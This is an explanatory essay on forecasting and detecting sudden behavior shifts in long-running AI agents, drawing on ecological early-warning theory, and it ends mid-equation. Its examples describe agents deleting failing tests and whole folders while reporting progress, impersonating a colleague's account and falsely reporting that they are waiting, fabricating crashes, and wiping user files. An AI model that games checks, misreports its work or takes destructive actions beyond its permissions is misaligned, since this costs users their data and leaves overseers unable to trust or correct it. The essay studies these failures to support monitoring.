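# Forecasting and Detecting Sudden Shifts in the Behavior of Long-Running AI Agents

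## What a sudden shift in an agent's behavior is, and what it would mean to forecast one

Forecasting sudden shifts in agent behavior means estimating, while an AI agent still works normally, whether it will soon fall into a different and lasting pattern of behavior. Engineers now let agents work unattended for hundreds or thousands of steps, and some runs go wrong abruptly after a long stretch of normal work. In studies of lakes, fisheries and past climates, ecologists and climate scientists have found statistics that sometimes change before the system abruptly shifts to a different state. Whether such statistics could warn of a shift in an agent depends first on how we define a shift and a warning.

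### Agents, runs and regimes

An agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps toward a goal. At each step the model receives the results of earlier steps, reasons in text and takes an action, such as running a command or sending a message. Software around the model, called the harness, carries out the action, returns the result and manages the model's context, which is the text it can draw on at any moment. Writers disagree about whether the harness is part of the agent. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, uses "agent" to mean the model and its prompting, while *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes the harness. For monitoring, it is safer to include the harness, because a fault there can change a run as abruptly as a fault in the model. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs from one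 public collection, a provider's content filter had shut down the coordinating model and the harness had then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

A run, which many papers call a trajectory, is one complete sequence of an agent's observations, reasoning and actions. Runs vary widely in length. In one test, agents manage a simulated vending-machine business. Petersson's talk on the test, *Vending-Bench* (2026), lists 2,000 turns for its second version and 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks on the same slide. A long run can also be a symptom of repeated failures, which Wang and colleagues point out can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty.

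From here on, we use an invented run of 200 steps as an example. A coding agent has to fix a web application's login code, which is in a folder called "auth", and its instructions forbid it to delete anything outside that folder. At step 90 the context is nearly full, so the harness replaces the early part with a summary that changes "do not delete outside auth" to "clean up irrelevant files". *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses this same change in wording to illustrate how a constraint can weaken in an agent's memory.

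| Steps | What the agent does | Steps it needs to resume work after a failed command |
|---|---|---|
| 1–90 | Reads code, edits a file, runs the tests, repeats | 1 or 2 |
| 91–120 | Same cycle, now working from the faulty summary | 3 to 5 |
| 121–150 | Same cycle, with detours: rereads files, retries identical commands | 6 to 9 |
| 151–154 | Deletes a failing test, then the folder that holds the tests | – |
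| 155–200 | Deletes whatever produces an error and reports progress | Does not resume |

A regime is a pattern of behavior that persists over many steps and returns after small disturbances. Steps 1 to 150 belong to one regime, because the agent returns to its cycle of reading, editing and testing after a failed command, though more and more slowly. Steps 155 to 200 belong to another. If an error message at step 170 states that the application needs the missing files, the agent deletes the file that raised the error and carries on. A regime shift is a change from one regime to another that takes much less time than the agent spends in either. Here the change takes four steps, while the regimes last 150 and 46. The new regime can also be better than the old one, as when an agent flounders for a hundred steps, finds the bug and then works steadily.

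Wang and colleagues describe a similar real run. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run contained 98 agent actions, so the waiting began after about 17, which is very little data for any statistic. The waiting persisted, but it is harder to say whether it would have survived a disturbance, since no reply or other interruption occurred.

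More direct evidence on that point comes from *Vending-Bench* (2025), the paper that introduced the vending-machine test. It reported that every model it covered had runs that derailed, some into "meltdown" loops from which the agents rarely recovered. In one case that The Decoder described, a model wrongly concluded that a supplier had defrauded it and sent the supplier increasingly extreme legal threats. These were models from early 2025, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the loops fit the definition of a regime well. A finding by Rodriguez and colleagues, described in the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), also fits. Agents under impossible constraints invented outside problems and even system crashes, and the pattern persisted after they were given accurate information mid-session.

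### Slow decline, single bad steps and lasting changes

Much of the literature puts all such trouble under the word "drift", which covers at least three different things.

Some changes in an agent's behavior are slow declines. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes agents that gradually lose their assigned character over a long session, until their answers are correct in content but "hollow in voice". *Agent Drift* (2026) simulated a decline of this kind, in which a stability score fell by 0.08 points per 50 interactions during the first hundred interactions and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. Because these figures come from a simulation, they don't measure how often real agents decline, but they do show how a decline can accelerate without any short interval that separates a "before" from an "after". To monitor this kind of decline, an operator needs to track the trend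 and set a limit on how far the behavior may move.

A single bad step is different from a change of regime. In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds in September 2026. SC Media UK's headline, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, attributes the deletion to junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside another. In April, the founder of the company PocketOS said that an agent had wiped out three months of customer data in nine seconds, according to Baba Aissa (2026) in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*. An agent can do this much damage without a change of regime, because it can issue one disastrous command during ordinary work and then continue as before. If nothing was weakening beforehand, no statistic computed on the earlier steps can help, and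 protection has to come from permissions and backups.

The remaining case is a lasting change of regime, and it is the one the borrowed statistics address. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) describes a meltdown as a transition from coherent but incorrect behavior to incoherent looping, self-contradiction and invented tool results. In that description the agent is already wrong before the transition, so a regime shift can come long after the first mistake.

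(The word has a looser use still. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) applies "baseline behavioural drift" to differences between the outputs of identical prompts, where nothing need change over time at all.)

Telling these cases apart requires frequent measurement. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for persona changes in long coding sessions, tested four Anthropic models at eight points up to step 1,500. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the measured gap was 0.04 at steps 1 and 5 and 0.68 at step 25. Either a jump at step 12 or a steady increase over the twenty steps after step 5 could produce those numbers. Sonnet 4.5 already showed a gap of 0.68 at step 1, so there were no earlier steps to check for a warning. Opus 4.1 showed no onset.

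*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) defines drift using the set of all acceptable ways to carry out a task. Drift begins at step *d* if the run matches some member of that set at every step before *d*, and no member fits the run from *d* onward. This definition is precise, and it rightly allows for several good ways of doing the same job. But a single fatal command satisfies it as well as a lasting change does, and the agent may return to useful work for a while after *d*. A program that finds *d* has therefore found a departure from the task, but not necessarily a regime shift.

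### Forecasting a shift and detecting one

Forecasting a shift means raising an alarm before it begins, while change detection means recognizing from incoming data that a shift has already begun. In the invented run, an alarm at step 141 is a forecast with a lead time of ten steps, and an alarm at step 156 is a detection five steps late. *Measuring What Persists* makes a similar distinction between leading and lagging indicators. It classes human ratings of an agent's answers as lagging, because the behavior has usually been deteriorating for some time before raters notice.

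Whether an alarm counts as a forecast or a detection depends on which event it is measured against, so that event has to be specified before a lead time is reported. Wang and colleagues had a language model read 95 failed runs in full and trace each failure to the earliest fault that led to it. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from fault to visible failure was 67% of the run. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) marks onset at the first step that violates the agent's role, goal or evidence, and excludes preparatory steps unless they themselves change the authorized course. In the invented run, the fault enters at step 90, the agent's behavior shifts at step 151, and the user may discover the missing files only at step 200. An alarm at step 141 therefore comes 51 steps after the fault, ten steps before the shift and 59 steps before the discovery.

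At step 141 every file still exists, so the operator, or an automatic rule, can use the ten steps to copy the repository, withdraw the agent's permission to delete, restore the original wording of the instruction, or require human approval for each further change. After step 154 these measures can still limit further damage, but a copy made then no longer contains the tests.

How much this matters depends on what the agent does between the shift and its detection. El Hamraoui and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the agent has only read data and the cause was temporary, rewinding its message history to an earlier step is enough. If the cause persists, such as a malicious document still in a mailbox, the agent also needs a record of what went wrong, or it will encounter the same trigger again. If the agent has changed anything outside its own message history, rewinding won't undo the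 change, so someone must reverse each change separately and refer any that can't be reversed to a human. Quick detection is therefore nearly as useful as a forecast for an agent that can only read. Forecasting is mainly useful for agents that send money, delete records or change settings.

Even a timely alarm can lead to the wrong remedy. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have sufficed in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have repeated. In the invented run, restoring a checkpoint from step 141 would likewise bring back the faulty summary along with the files. A person or system must also act on the alarm. Something flagged a deviation in 31% of the failed runs, but the response did not remove it in any of them.

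Ten steps may also pass quickly. The agent that waited for Alex Turner took 98 actions in 22 minutes, and at that pace ten steps last a little over two minutes. That is enough time for an automatic rule to withdraw a permission, but probably not for a person who first has to read the log.

### A ball in a valley that grows shallower

The reason to think a forecast might be possible comes from ecology. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, a 2009 review in *Nature* by Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, argued that very different systems behave alike as they approach certain tipping points. It brought together earlier research, including Robert May's 1977 work on ecosystems with several stable states and C. Wissel's 1984 paper on how long systems take to recover near a threshold.

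Their picture is a ball in a valley. The ball's position stands for the state of the system, such as the number of fish in a lake, and the valley stands for a regime. Small disturbances, such as a cold week, push the ball off the valley floor, and the slopes bring it back. The valley's shape depends on an outside condition called a control parameter, such as the rate of fishing. As this condition slowly changes, the valley grows shallower while the ball still lies near the bottom, so the average state may give little sign of trouble. But on gentler slopes the ball rolls back more slowly after each push, an effect known as critical slowing down. New pushes arrive before the ball has recovered from earlier ones, so it wanders farther, and its position at any moment more closely resembles its position a moment before. The valley finally disappears at a value of the control parameter called a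 bifurcation, and the ball rolls into the next valley. Returning the fishing rate to its last safe value may not bring the ball back, because the slopes of the new valley now hold it there.

Scheffer and colleagues illustrated the effect with a model of a harvested population. When they raised the maximum harvest rate from 1 to 2.6, close to the tipping point, the standard deviation of the fluctuations grew from 0.016 to 0.091. The autocorrelation, which is the correlation between one state and the next, rose from 0.76 to 0.90. Rising variance and rising autocorrelation are the main warning indicators that ecologists have since tried on real data. Both can be derived in a few steps from the slower recovery.

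In the coding agent example, the ball's position would correspond to some number computed at each step, the pushes to failed commands, and the slower return to the lengthening detours in the table. The control parameter might be the amount of text in the context or the number of unsolved subtasks. This remains an analogy until someone shows that agents have such valleys.

A hard enough kick can also knock a ball out of a deep valley, and then the slopes can't be used to predict it. For an agent, an ordinary error can be such a kick. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) exposed agents to errors such as a missing file or a web page that returned "404", and found unsafe behavior of medium or high severity in 1,297 of 2,000 runs. The study did not measure how long the behavior lasted, so it is unknown how many of these cases were shifts of regime. But many of them followed one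 identifiable event, and in those cases the agent may have been as stable as ever one step earlier.

### Three questions for any warning

Ecologists have learned to be careful with rising indicators. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) separates three requirements that enthusiasts for these indicators tend to treat as one.

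Dynamical plausibility means that the system can go through the kind of transition for which theory predicts the signal. For the coding agent, that requires a working regime that gradually loses stability before the agent leaves it. If the faulty summary had made the agent start deleting at step 91, there would have been no earlier signal from which to forecast the shift. Proverbio and colleagues recommend checking plausibility before computing any indicator, because people who already assume that a tipping point exists can easily read a rising curve as a warning.

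A signal is detectable if the available measurements can show it, which depends on how often they arrive, how noisy they are, how many there are and how closely they track the state of interest. If one command in ten fails, the 150 steps before the invented shift contain about fifteen recoveries, and any stretch of 50 steps contains about five. With so few recoveries, an increase in recovery time from two steps to eight might stand out, but a real increase from two to three would not.

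A signal has predictive utility if it gives specific and timely information about a coming shift, beyond what ordinary changes in the system already reveal. Suppose the operator has a hundred similar runs, and recoveries take longer toward the end of nearly all of them because the easy bugs come first. The lengthening is real, but it doesn't help the operator pick out the run that will start deleting files. To find this out, the operator needs runs in which no shift occurred and a simpler indicator to compare against, such as a count of failed tests. In their study of honeybees, Proverbio and colleagues had healthy colonies for comparison. The expected trends appeared, but they separated collapsing colonies from surviving ones poorly.

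## Deciding whether a shift could give warning

An agent can leave a regime in several ways, only some of which involve the gradual weakening that warning indicators measure. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) sorts abrupt shifts into those caused by a bifurcation, by noise, and by conditions that change too fast for the system to follow. A large shock from outside can also cause one. Critical slowing down is associated with shifts caused by a bifurcation, and can be derived from one short equation.

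### Slowing down in the simplest case

Take a system whose state x changes at the speed

dx/dt = m − x²

where m is the control parameter. The system rests where dx/dt is zero, which for positive m happens at x = √m and at x = −√m. Slightly above √m, x² is larger than m and x falls back. Slightly below, x rises again. So √m is stable, like the floor of a valley. At −√m the directions are the other way round and any small push grows, as it would on a ridge. When m falls toward zero, the floor and the ridge move together, and at m = 0 they meet and disappear. For negative m nothing stops x from falling. Mathematicians call this a fold bifurcation, or saddle-node bifurcation.

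To find the speed of recovery, push the system a small distance y off the valley floor, so that x = √m + y. Then

dy/dt = m − (√m + y)² = −2√m·y − y²

For a small push, y² is negligible, and y shrinks exponentially at the rate 2√m. This recovery rate is 2 when m = 1 and 0.2 when m = 0.01, so the same push takes ten times as long to fade. If m falls steadily from 1 to 0, most of the slowing comes late. The rate is still 1.41 when m = 0.5 and reaches 1 only when m = 0.25.

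Real systems receive small pushes all the time. Suppose that these random pushes add variance σ² per unit of time, and write κ for the recovery rate. Recovery shrinks each deviation at the rate κ, and therefore shrinks squared deviations at the rate 2κ. The variance stops changing when gain and loss balance, that is when σ² = 2κ × variance, which gives

variance = σ²/(2κ)

The autocorrelation is the correlation between two measurements taken a time Δt apart. A fraction e^(−κΔt) of the first deviation remains at the second measurement, and the pushes in between are independent of the first deviation. The autocorrelation is therefore e^(−κΔt), which approaches 1 as κ approaches zero. *Statistical warning indicators for abrupt transitions in dynamical systems* (Suerhoff, Morr and colleagues, 2026) gives both formulas in this form.

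| m | Stable state √m | Recovery rate 2√m | Variance, compared with m = 1 | Lag-1 autocorrelation, Δt = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 times | 0.37 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5 times | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 times | 0.82 |

With measurements ten times as frequent, the autocorrelation would rise from 0.82 to 0.98 over the same approach. Because the value depends on the measurement interval, 0.82 is not a warning by itself, and only a rise at a fixed interval can be used as evidence. A rise in variance alone is also ambiguous, because stronger pushes increase the variance even if m stays the same, but don't change the autocorrelation. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (Ritchie and Sieber, 2015) discusses climate work by Ditlevsen and Johnsen, who for this reason accepted only a rise in both variance and autocorrelation as evidence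 of an approaching fold.

An agent might approach a fold as its task load grows. (This example and those that follow are hypothetical.) With each additional unfinished subtask, the agent takes a little longer to get back to its plan after a failed command. At some load, it no longer gets back at all.

### Shifts caused by chance

Random pushes can also carry a system over the ridge while m stays constant. How often this happens depends on how high the ridge stands above the valley floor, which for this equation is 4m^(3/2)/3. With D = σ²/2 for the intensity of the noise, the number of escapes per unit of time is approximately

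(√m/π) · e^(−4m^(3/2)/(3D))

This is a case of Kramers' law, a formula for mean escape times that *Kramers' law* (2011) reviews, and it holds when the ridge is much higher than D. Because of the exponential, the mean wait is very sensitive to D. At m = 1, doubling D from 0.1 to 0.2 shortens the wait from about 1.9 million time units to about 2,500.

The indicators do not rise beforehand in either case, because m and D are constant and so the recovery rate, variance and autocorrelation are too. Knowing how long the system has already lasted does not help either, since the chance of escape is the same in every interval. For an agent, the push could be an unlucky sample. A language model draws each word from a probability distribution, and a coding agent might write once in ten thousand steps that the tests are obsolete. The sentence then stays in its context, and later steps build on it. An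 operator could estimate from many such runs how often this happens, but could not predict which run will be next.

*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) describes an apparent exception. In its simulations, variance and autocorrelation often rose before shifts caused purely by chance. The ecologist John Drake suggested using this rise for forecasting. Boettiger and Hastings responded in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) with a model that has only one stable state and so cannot shift. They selected the simulated series that happened to stray far from this state, and the indicators rose in those too. Large excursions are rare and brief, and during one the state moves mostly in one direction, which raises both statistics. The rise is therefore part of the excursion, and by the time anyone can measure it, most of the time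 to respond has passed.

Often m falls and noise acts at the same time. *Predictability of escape for a stochastic saddle-node bifurcation* (Herbert and Bouchet, 2017) showed that, for the equation above with m falling at a constant speed r, which of them triggers the jump depends on the ratio D/r. If D/r is below about 4, the system on average jumps shortly after the bifurcation, because it needs some time to fall. If it is above that, noise on average triggers the jump before the bifurcation. Suppose that D = 0.01 and m falls from 1 to 0 over 10,000 time units, so that D/r = 100. By Herbert and Bouchet's approximation, half of all such systems have jumped by the time m reaches 0.08. At that point the recovery rate has dropped from 2 to 0.57 and the autocorrelation has risen from 0.14 to 0.56. These changes give some warning, but the system usually jumps before the autocorrelation gets close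 to 1, so anyone who waits for that will usually miss the shift. For one climate series, *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) estimated a median date for the jump 11,000 years before the median date for the bifurcation.

### Conditions that change too fast

A valley can keep its shape and still lose the ball if it moves. Let the whole landscape travel at a speed v:

dx/dt = m − (x − vt)²

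The system trails behind the valley floor, on the side nearer the ridge. Its position relative to the moving landscape is z = x − vt, and the equation becomes dz/dt = (m − v) − z². This is the fold equation with m − v in place of m. Ashwin and colleagues showed that the system can keep up with the valley as long as v is smaller than m. At higher speeds it ends up beyond the ridge, even though the valley's depth hasn't changed.

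If v increased very slowly, recovery would slow down just as it does when m falls. But v can also rise as fast as the system recovers, which gives the indicators little time to react. Ritchie and Sieber studied a landscape that speeds up and then stops, never moving quite fast enough to cause a shift without noise. Variance and autocorrelation both rose, but when the landscape was moving fastest, autocorrelation had only just begun to increase and variance had not yet increased noticeably. Escape was most likely 1.5 time units later, about three times as long as a small push in that model takes to fade to a third of its size. Ritchie and Sieber computed the indicators at each instant over the whole distribution of possible runs. An operator with a single run has to average over time instead, and 1.5 time units is too short for that.

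The rise can also occur without a shift. In *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping*, Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026) compared simulated runs that shifted with runs that did not. In an oscillator that can shift when outside conditions change too fast, variance and autocorrelation rose in both groups. They separated the groups better by using a model to predict the next state from the present state and the changing outside condition, and taking the prediction error as the indicator. This requires a record of the outside condition, which may be easy to get for an agent.

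A user might revise the requirements for a login page every five steps, when the agent needs up to twenty steps to meet any one version. The agent then edits code for requirements that no longer apply, falls further behind, and eventually patches whatever the latest message mentions. In this case, the timing of the user's messages would be more informative than the agent's recovery times.

### Shocks from outside

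*Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) lists large external forces among the causes of rapid shifts that critical slowing down would not be expected to precede. In the fold equation, one downward push of more than 2√m carries the system from the valley floor past the ridge. A shock can also change the conditions. For instance, if m drops from 1 to −0.1 in a single step, the valley vanishes. An agent might receive a misleading tool result, such as a message that a folder contains only temporary copies, or the harness might truncate its memory and drop the rule against deleting files. The agent's earlier steps contain no trace of either event.

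The indicators may still be of some use here. The push needed to cross the ridge and the recovery rate both shrink from 2 to 0.2 as m falls from 1 to 0.01. A slowly recovering system is therefore vulnerable to smaller shocks, even if nobody can predict when the next one will arrive. Slow recovery could be a reason for an operator to postpone a risky operation, such as shortening the context, until the agent recovers quickly again.

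### What the theory requires, and what an agent offers

Slowing down gives warning only if the system has a stable state, the control parameter changes slowly, the noise is small, and the observed variable reflects the direction in which the system is losing stability. Whether an agent meets these conditions depends on how one defines its state.

In the fold equation, the present value of x contains everything about the past that matters for the future. The closest equivalent for an agent is its whole context, together with the files and tools it can reach. But the context grows with every step, so the agent never fully returns to an earlier state. A summary measure, such as the number of steps the agent needs to resume work after an error, can return to its usual level. Since this measure leaves out nearly all of the context, two runs with the same value can have very different futures.

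*A Stochastic Dynamical Theory of LLM Self-Adversariality* (Carson, 2025) describes a model's reasoning by one number x between 0 and 1, the severity of its bias or toxicity. It treats x as memoryless, though Carson acknowledges that this is not strictly true because the model can refer back to earlier text. Severity changes at an average rate of αx(1 − x) − βx² + γ, where α is the strength of self-reinforcement, β is the effect of alignment training and γ is bias that arises spontaneously. Carson expects a transition to runaway severity when α equals β, possibly with critical slowing down, but the equation does not support this. With γ = 0, severity settles at α/(α + β), which passes smoothly through one half when α equals β. The recovery rate there is α, so it does not fall to zero as it would with critical slowing down. The paper contains no measurements from real models, so it offers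 a way to describe an agent but no evidence that agents slow down.

**A stable state.** An agent's work usually progresses instead of staying near a stable state. The number of edited files or finished subtasks rises throughout a good run, so a monitor needs a quantity that would stay level if all were well. Many agents also work in cycles of reading, editing and testing. Suerhoff and colleagues computed each indicator once per cycle in a simulated system with a strong, slow cycle, and found that the timing of the jumps within the cycle gave the best warning. If the system's behavior is chaotic, the usual signs can reverse. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model of a hunted prey population in which the variance falls before the collapse while the autocorrelation rises.

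**A slowly changing control parameter.** The usual analysis assumes that conditions change much more slowly than the system recovers, but Ashwin and colleagues point out that there is no general reason to expect this. A context that grows by a small amount per step may meet the assumption. In the invented coding run, the decline after the faulty summary lasts 60 steps, and by the end a single recovery takes six to nine steps, so the two timescales are poorly separated. The replacement of the context with a summary at step 90 is abrupt and does not meet the assumption.

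**Small noise.** Part of an agent's noise comes from sampling, which developers can reduce by making the model choose its most probable words more often. The rest comes from tools, web pages and other people. Besides small noise, the formulas above assume that the random pushes keep the same strength and are independent of each other. In Carson's equation the noise grows with severity, so the variance can rise without any slowing down. An agent's pushes are also hardly independent, because a wrong sentence stays in the context and can mislead the agent again at each later step. This raises the autocorrelation even if the agent is as stable as before.

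Warning signs may appear in only some of the variables being monitored. Boerlijst and colleagues, whose work Boettiger and colleagues summarize, modeled a population of juveniles, adults and predators as it approached a fold. The indicators rose only in the number of juveniles, and only when the noise acted on the juveniles alone. When the same noise acted on all three groups, no indicator rose. Similarly, if the rule about deleting files is gradually losing its influence on an agent's behavior, counting the agent's words per step may give no warning.

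Between two summaries of its context, an agent may well have slowly changing conditions and some quantity that returns to a normal level. Independent noise is the requirement least likely to be met. Choosing which variable to track is largely guesswork until someone checks the choice against actual shifts.

### Does an abrupt collapse rule out a warning?

A broader objection is that agents belong to a class of systems that shift abruptly without critical slowing down. Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, model an adaptive system as a set of probabilities for its possible behaviors. Feedback of strength α makes common behaviors more common, while a novelty term β keeps returning a little probability to the others. Once α exceeds a threshold, nearly all the probability gathers on a few behaviors. In one simulation, a temporary fifteenfold increase in novelty did not undo this collapse.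 In a revised version from March 2026, they class the abrupt form of the collapse as a first-order transition and conclude that critical slowing down does not precede it, except at fold bifurcations.

The conclusion comes from physics. A first-order transition is a discontinuous change, such as the freezing of water. Hagstrom and Levin (2021), in *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions*, explain why the textbook version has no precursors. It happens when a second valley becomes deeper than the one the system is in, and the shape of the first valley does not change in any special way at that point. But a system need not move at once. Diamond is less stable than graphite at ordinary temperature and pressure, yet it stays diamond because the ridge between the two states is too high. If conditions keep changing, the occupied valley may disappear,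 at what physicists call the spinodal point. This point is a fold, and the system's recovery slows as it approaches.

An abrupt jump can thus still come with a warning. According to *Theoretical analysis for critical fluctuations of relaxation trajectory near a saddle-node bifurcation* (2010), a fold with noise is the simplest system that combines a discontinuous transition with growing fluctuations. No warning appears if noise triggers the jump before the valley has become noticeably shallower. This happens in many physical materials, which is why physicists have rarely observed slowing down at a spinodal point.

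Truong and Truong's own model also shows critical slowing down before an abrupt collapse. In the revised version, each step multiplies a small deviation from the evenly spread state by (1 − β)α, and the collapse threshold lies where this factor reaches 1. With β = 0.05, a deviation shrinks to a hundredth of its size in about six steps if α = 0.5, but takes about 90 steps if α = 1, just below the threshold of 1.05. Strong noise could still cause the collapse before α reaches the threshold, because the collapsed state is already stable at some lower values of α.

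The objection therefore applies only to shifts that noise triggers early, not to all abrupt shifts. It is also unclear whether it applies to agents, because the AI example in *Entropy Collapse* is the loss of variety in models retrained on their own output, which happens over rounds of training rather than within a run.

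## Checking whether language-model agents shift suddenly

Before looking for warning signs, we should check whether agents shift suddenly at all. A sudden shift would make an agent do well on short tasks and badly on long ones, but so would small, unrelated mistakes that add up over a run.

### Compounding error

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, regardless of what happened before, and a single mistake makes the run fail. The probability that a run of n steps succeeds is then 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and 5% for 300. This probability falls smoothly, and the agent itself doesn't change during the run. Half of all runs contain a mistake by step 69, but as with shifts caused by chance, the earlier steps don't help predict which run will fail next.

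Pass-or-fail scoring can make a small drop in accuracy look like a sudden shift. If an agent must get all 100 steps of a task right to pass, it passes 90% of the time when its accuracy per step is 99.9%, 37% of the time at 99%, and 5% of the time at 97%. If a developer makes the task slightly harder and accuracy per step falls from 99.9% to 97%, the pass rate falls from 90% to 5%, while a score that counts correct steps falls by only about three percentage points.

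*Beyond pass@1* measured how success declines as tasks get longer. Ten open-weight models attempted 396 tasks three times each, with the tasks grouped by how long a person would need. In a standard harness, the mean success rate was 76.3% for tasks of up to 5 minutes, 59.8% for 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% for 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52.1% for anything longer. The paper concludes that for most models success falls faster than a constant error rate would predict. For example, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If a long task has four times as many steps, a constant error rate would give a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, on long tasks, but the model reached only 22%.

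But in the same calculation for all ten models, eight did better on the long tasks than a constant error rate predicts. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model reached 63%, where the prediction was 30%. The factor of four is also a guess. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25.

*Beyond pass@1* attributes the faster declines to errors that persist because agents tend to stick to a wrong hypothesis once they have formed one. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. We would expect persistent errors in a bad regime. However, persistence lowers the success rate only if the agent could otherwise have repaired the errors. If any single error is fatal, errors that cluster in a few runs leave more runs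 without errors, so success declines more slowly than it would if errors were unrelated.

An average over many runs can't show whether agents shift suddenly. If every failing run went wrong within a single step, but at a random point, the average success rate would still decline smoothly with task length. To find sudden shifts, researchers have to follow individual runs step by step.

### A cliff between easier and harder tasks

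*World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to check whether language-model agents shift suddenly. Song and Cai built three simulated environments in which the true state of the world is known at every step. In the main one, StatefulPuzzle, an agent moves objects between rooms and containers to reach a series of subgoals. State size is the number of rooms, containers and objects the agent must track. State dependency is the number of conditions that connect each subgoal to the current state, such as a container having to be free.

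Song and Cai ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 puzzles at each of 16 combinations of state size (5, 10, 20 and 40) and dependency level (1, 2, 4 and 6), with at most 40 steps per run. They counted a cliff only where a statistical test at the 1% level showed that success fell by more than 30 percentage points between neighboring settings. With 100 runs per setting, the observed drop must be roughly 40 to 45 points to pass this test. The agent solved every puzzle at size 5, fewer at size 10, and none at size 20 or 40. In a finer scan at the lowest dependency level, the boundary was at a size of about 14.

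The other two environments gave similar results. In GraphNav, where the agent finds its way through rooms with locked doors, size and dependency both reduced success. In ToolDAG, where the agent makes tool calls that use the outputs of earlier calls, dependency already reduced success at size 5, and the agent never succeeded at size 20 or above.

Song and Cai argue that gradual error accumulation would produce a smooth decline instead. This is the weakest part of their case, because an error rate that grows smoothly with state size could produce the same sharp drop. If a puzzle needs 40 correct steps in a row, success falls from 96% to 1.5% as the error rate per step rises from 0.1% to 10%. They also chose their main environment, StatefulPuzzle, partly because success dropped steeply in it. In a pilot with ten runs per level, it was the only candidate in which success fell steadily as dependency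 increased and dropped by at least 20 points between neighboring levels for both models they tried.

The step-by-step records are more informative. After each action, a separate call to the model updated a structured list of the agent's beliefs, and the researchers compared this list with the simulator's true state. They counted the agent's picture of the world as having failed at the first step where average agreement over a short window fell below one half, and compared that step with the step of the first invalid action. The table covers collapsed runs near the cliff, and only those in which both events occurred.

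| Environment and model | Runs | Picture failed first | Same step | Invalid action first | Agreement three steps before the invalid action | Agreement at that action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatefulPuzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82 | 78% | 22% | 0% | 84% | 39% |
| StatefulPuzzle, GPT-4o mini | 67 | 75% | 24% | 1% | 88% | 44% |
| GraphNav, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76 | 72% | 25% | 3% | 81% | 41% |
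| GraphNav, GPT-4o mini | 61 | 71% | 26% | 3% | 86% | 46% |
| ToolDAG, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88 | 76% | 22% | 2% | 79% | 37% |
| ToolDAG, GPT-4o mini | 73 | 73% | 25% | 2% | 84% | 42% |

The median lead was two steps in all six cases. So these agents usually lost track of the world before they took an invalid action, and the loss took only a few steps on average. Even here, the average doesn't show whether agreement fell by about 15 points per step in each run or dropped all at once, one step before the invalid action in some runs and three steps before in others.

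Two steps of warning would be of limited use. An operator outside a simulator doesn't know the true state and would need a substitute for it. The comparison also covers only collapsed runs, so it doesn't show how often an agent's picture of the state fails briefly and then recovers.

A sharp drop in success across task settings is different from a sudden change within a run. State size, the control parameter here, stays fixed throughout each run. The grid shows that agents with 20 objects fail where agents with 5 succeed, but no agent went from 5 to 20. A direct test would start a run with 5 objects and add one every few steps, while measuring how long the agent takes to correct its list after a mistake. The experimenter could then remove objects. If an agent collapsed at 14 objects and recovered only at 8, it would have two stable states between 8 and 14 objects, as the fold picture requires.

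The boundary for current agents is also hard to estimate, because all the models tested are small or old by the standards of late 2026. At the lowest dependency, the boundary was about 10 for Llama-3 70B, 14 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 16 for GPT-4o and 19 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini reached it later than the larger GPT-4o, which doesn't fit Song and Cai's claim that stronger models reach it later.

### Competition for attention

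A theory from physics predicts sudden changes within a single response. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) derives a formula for when a model's output switches from good to bad. The formula describes a single attention head, one of many such components in a language model.

An attention head represents each piece of text as a vector, which is a list of numbers. To determine what comes next, it forms a weighted average of all the vectors so far. Each vector's weight depends on its dot product with the latest vector (the sum of the products of matching entries), which measures how well the two align. Let P stand for the prompt, G for good output and B for bad output. The head produces G if the average has a larger dot product with G than with B, and otherwise produces B.

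After n good outputs, the latest vector is G. The prompt then has a weight proportional to e^(P·G), and each good output a weight proportional to e^(G·G). The next output is good as long as this balance is positive:

e^(P·G) × P·(G − B) + n × e^(G·G) × G·(G − B)

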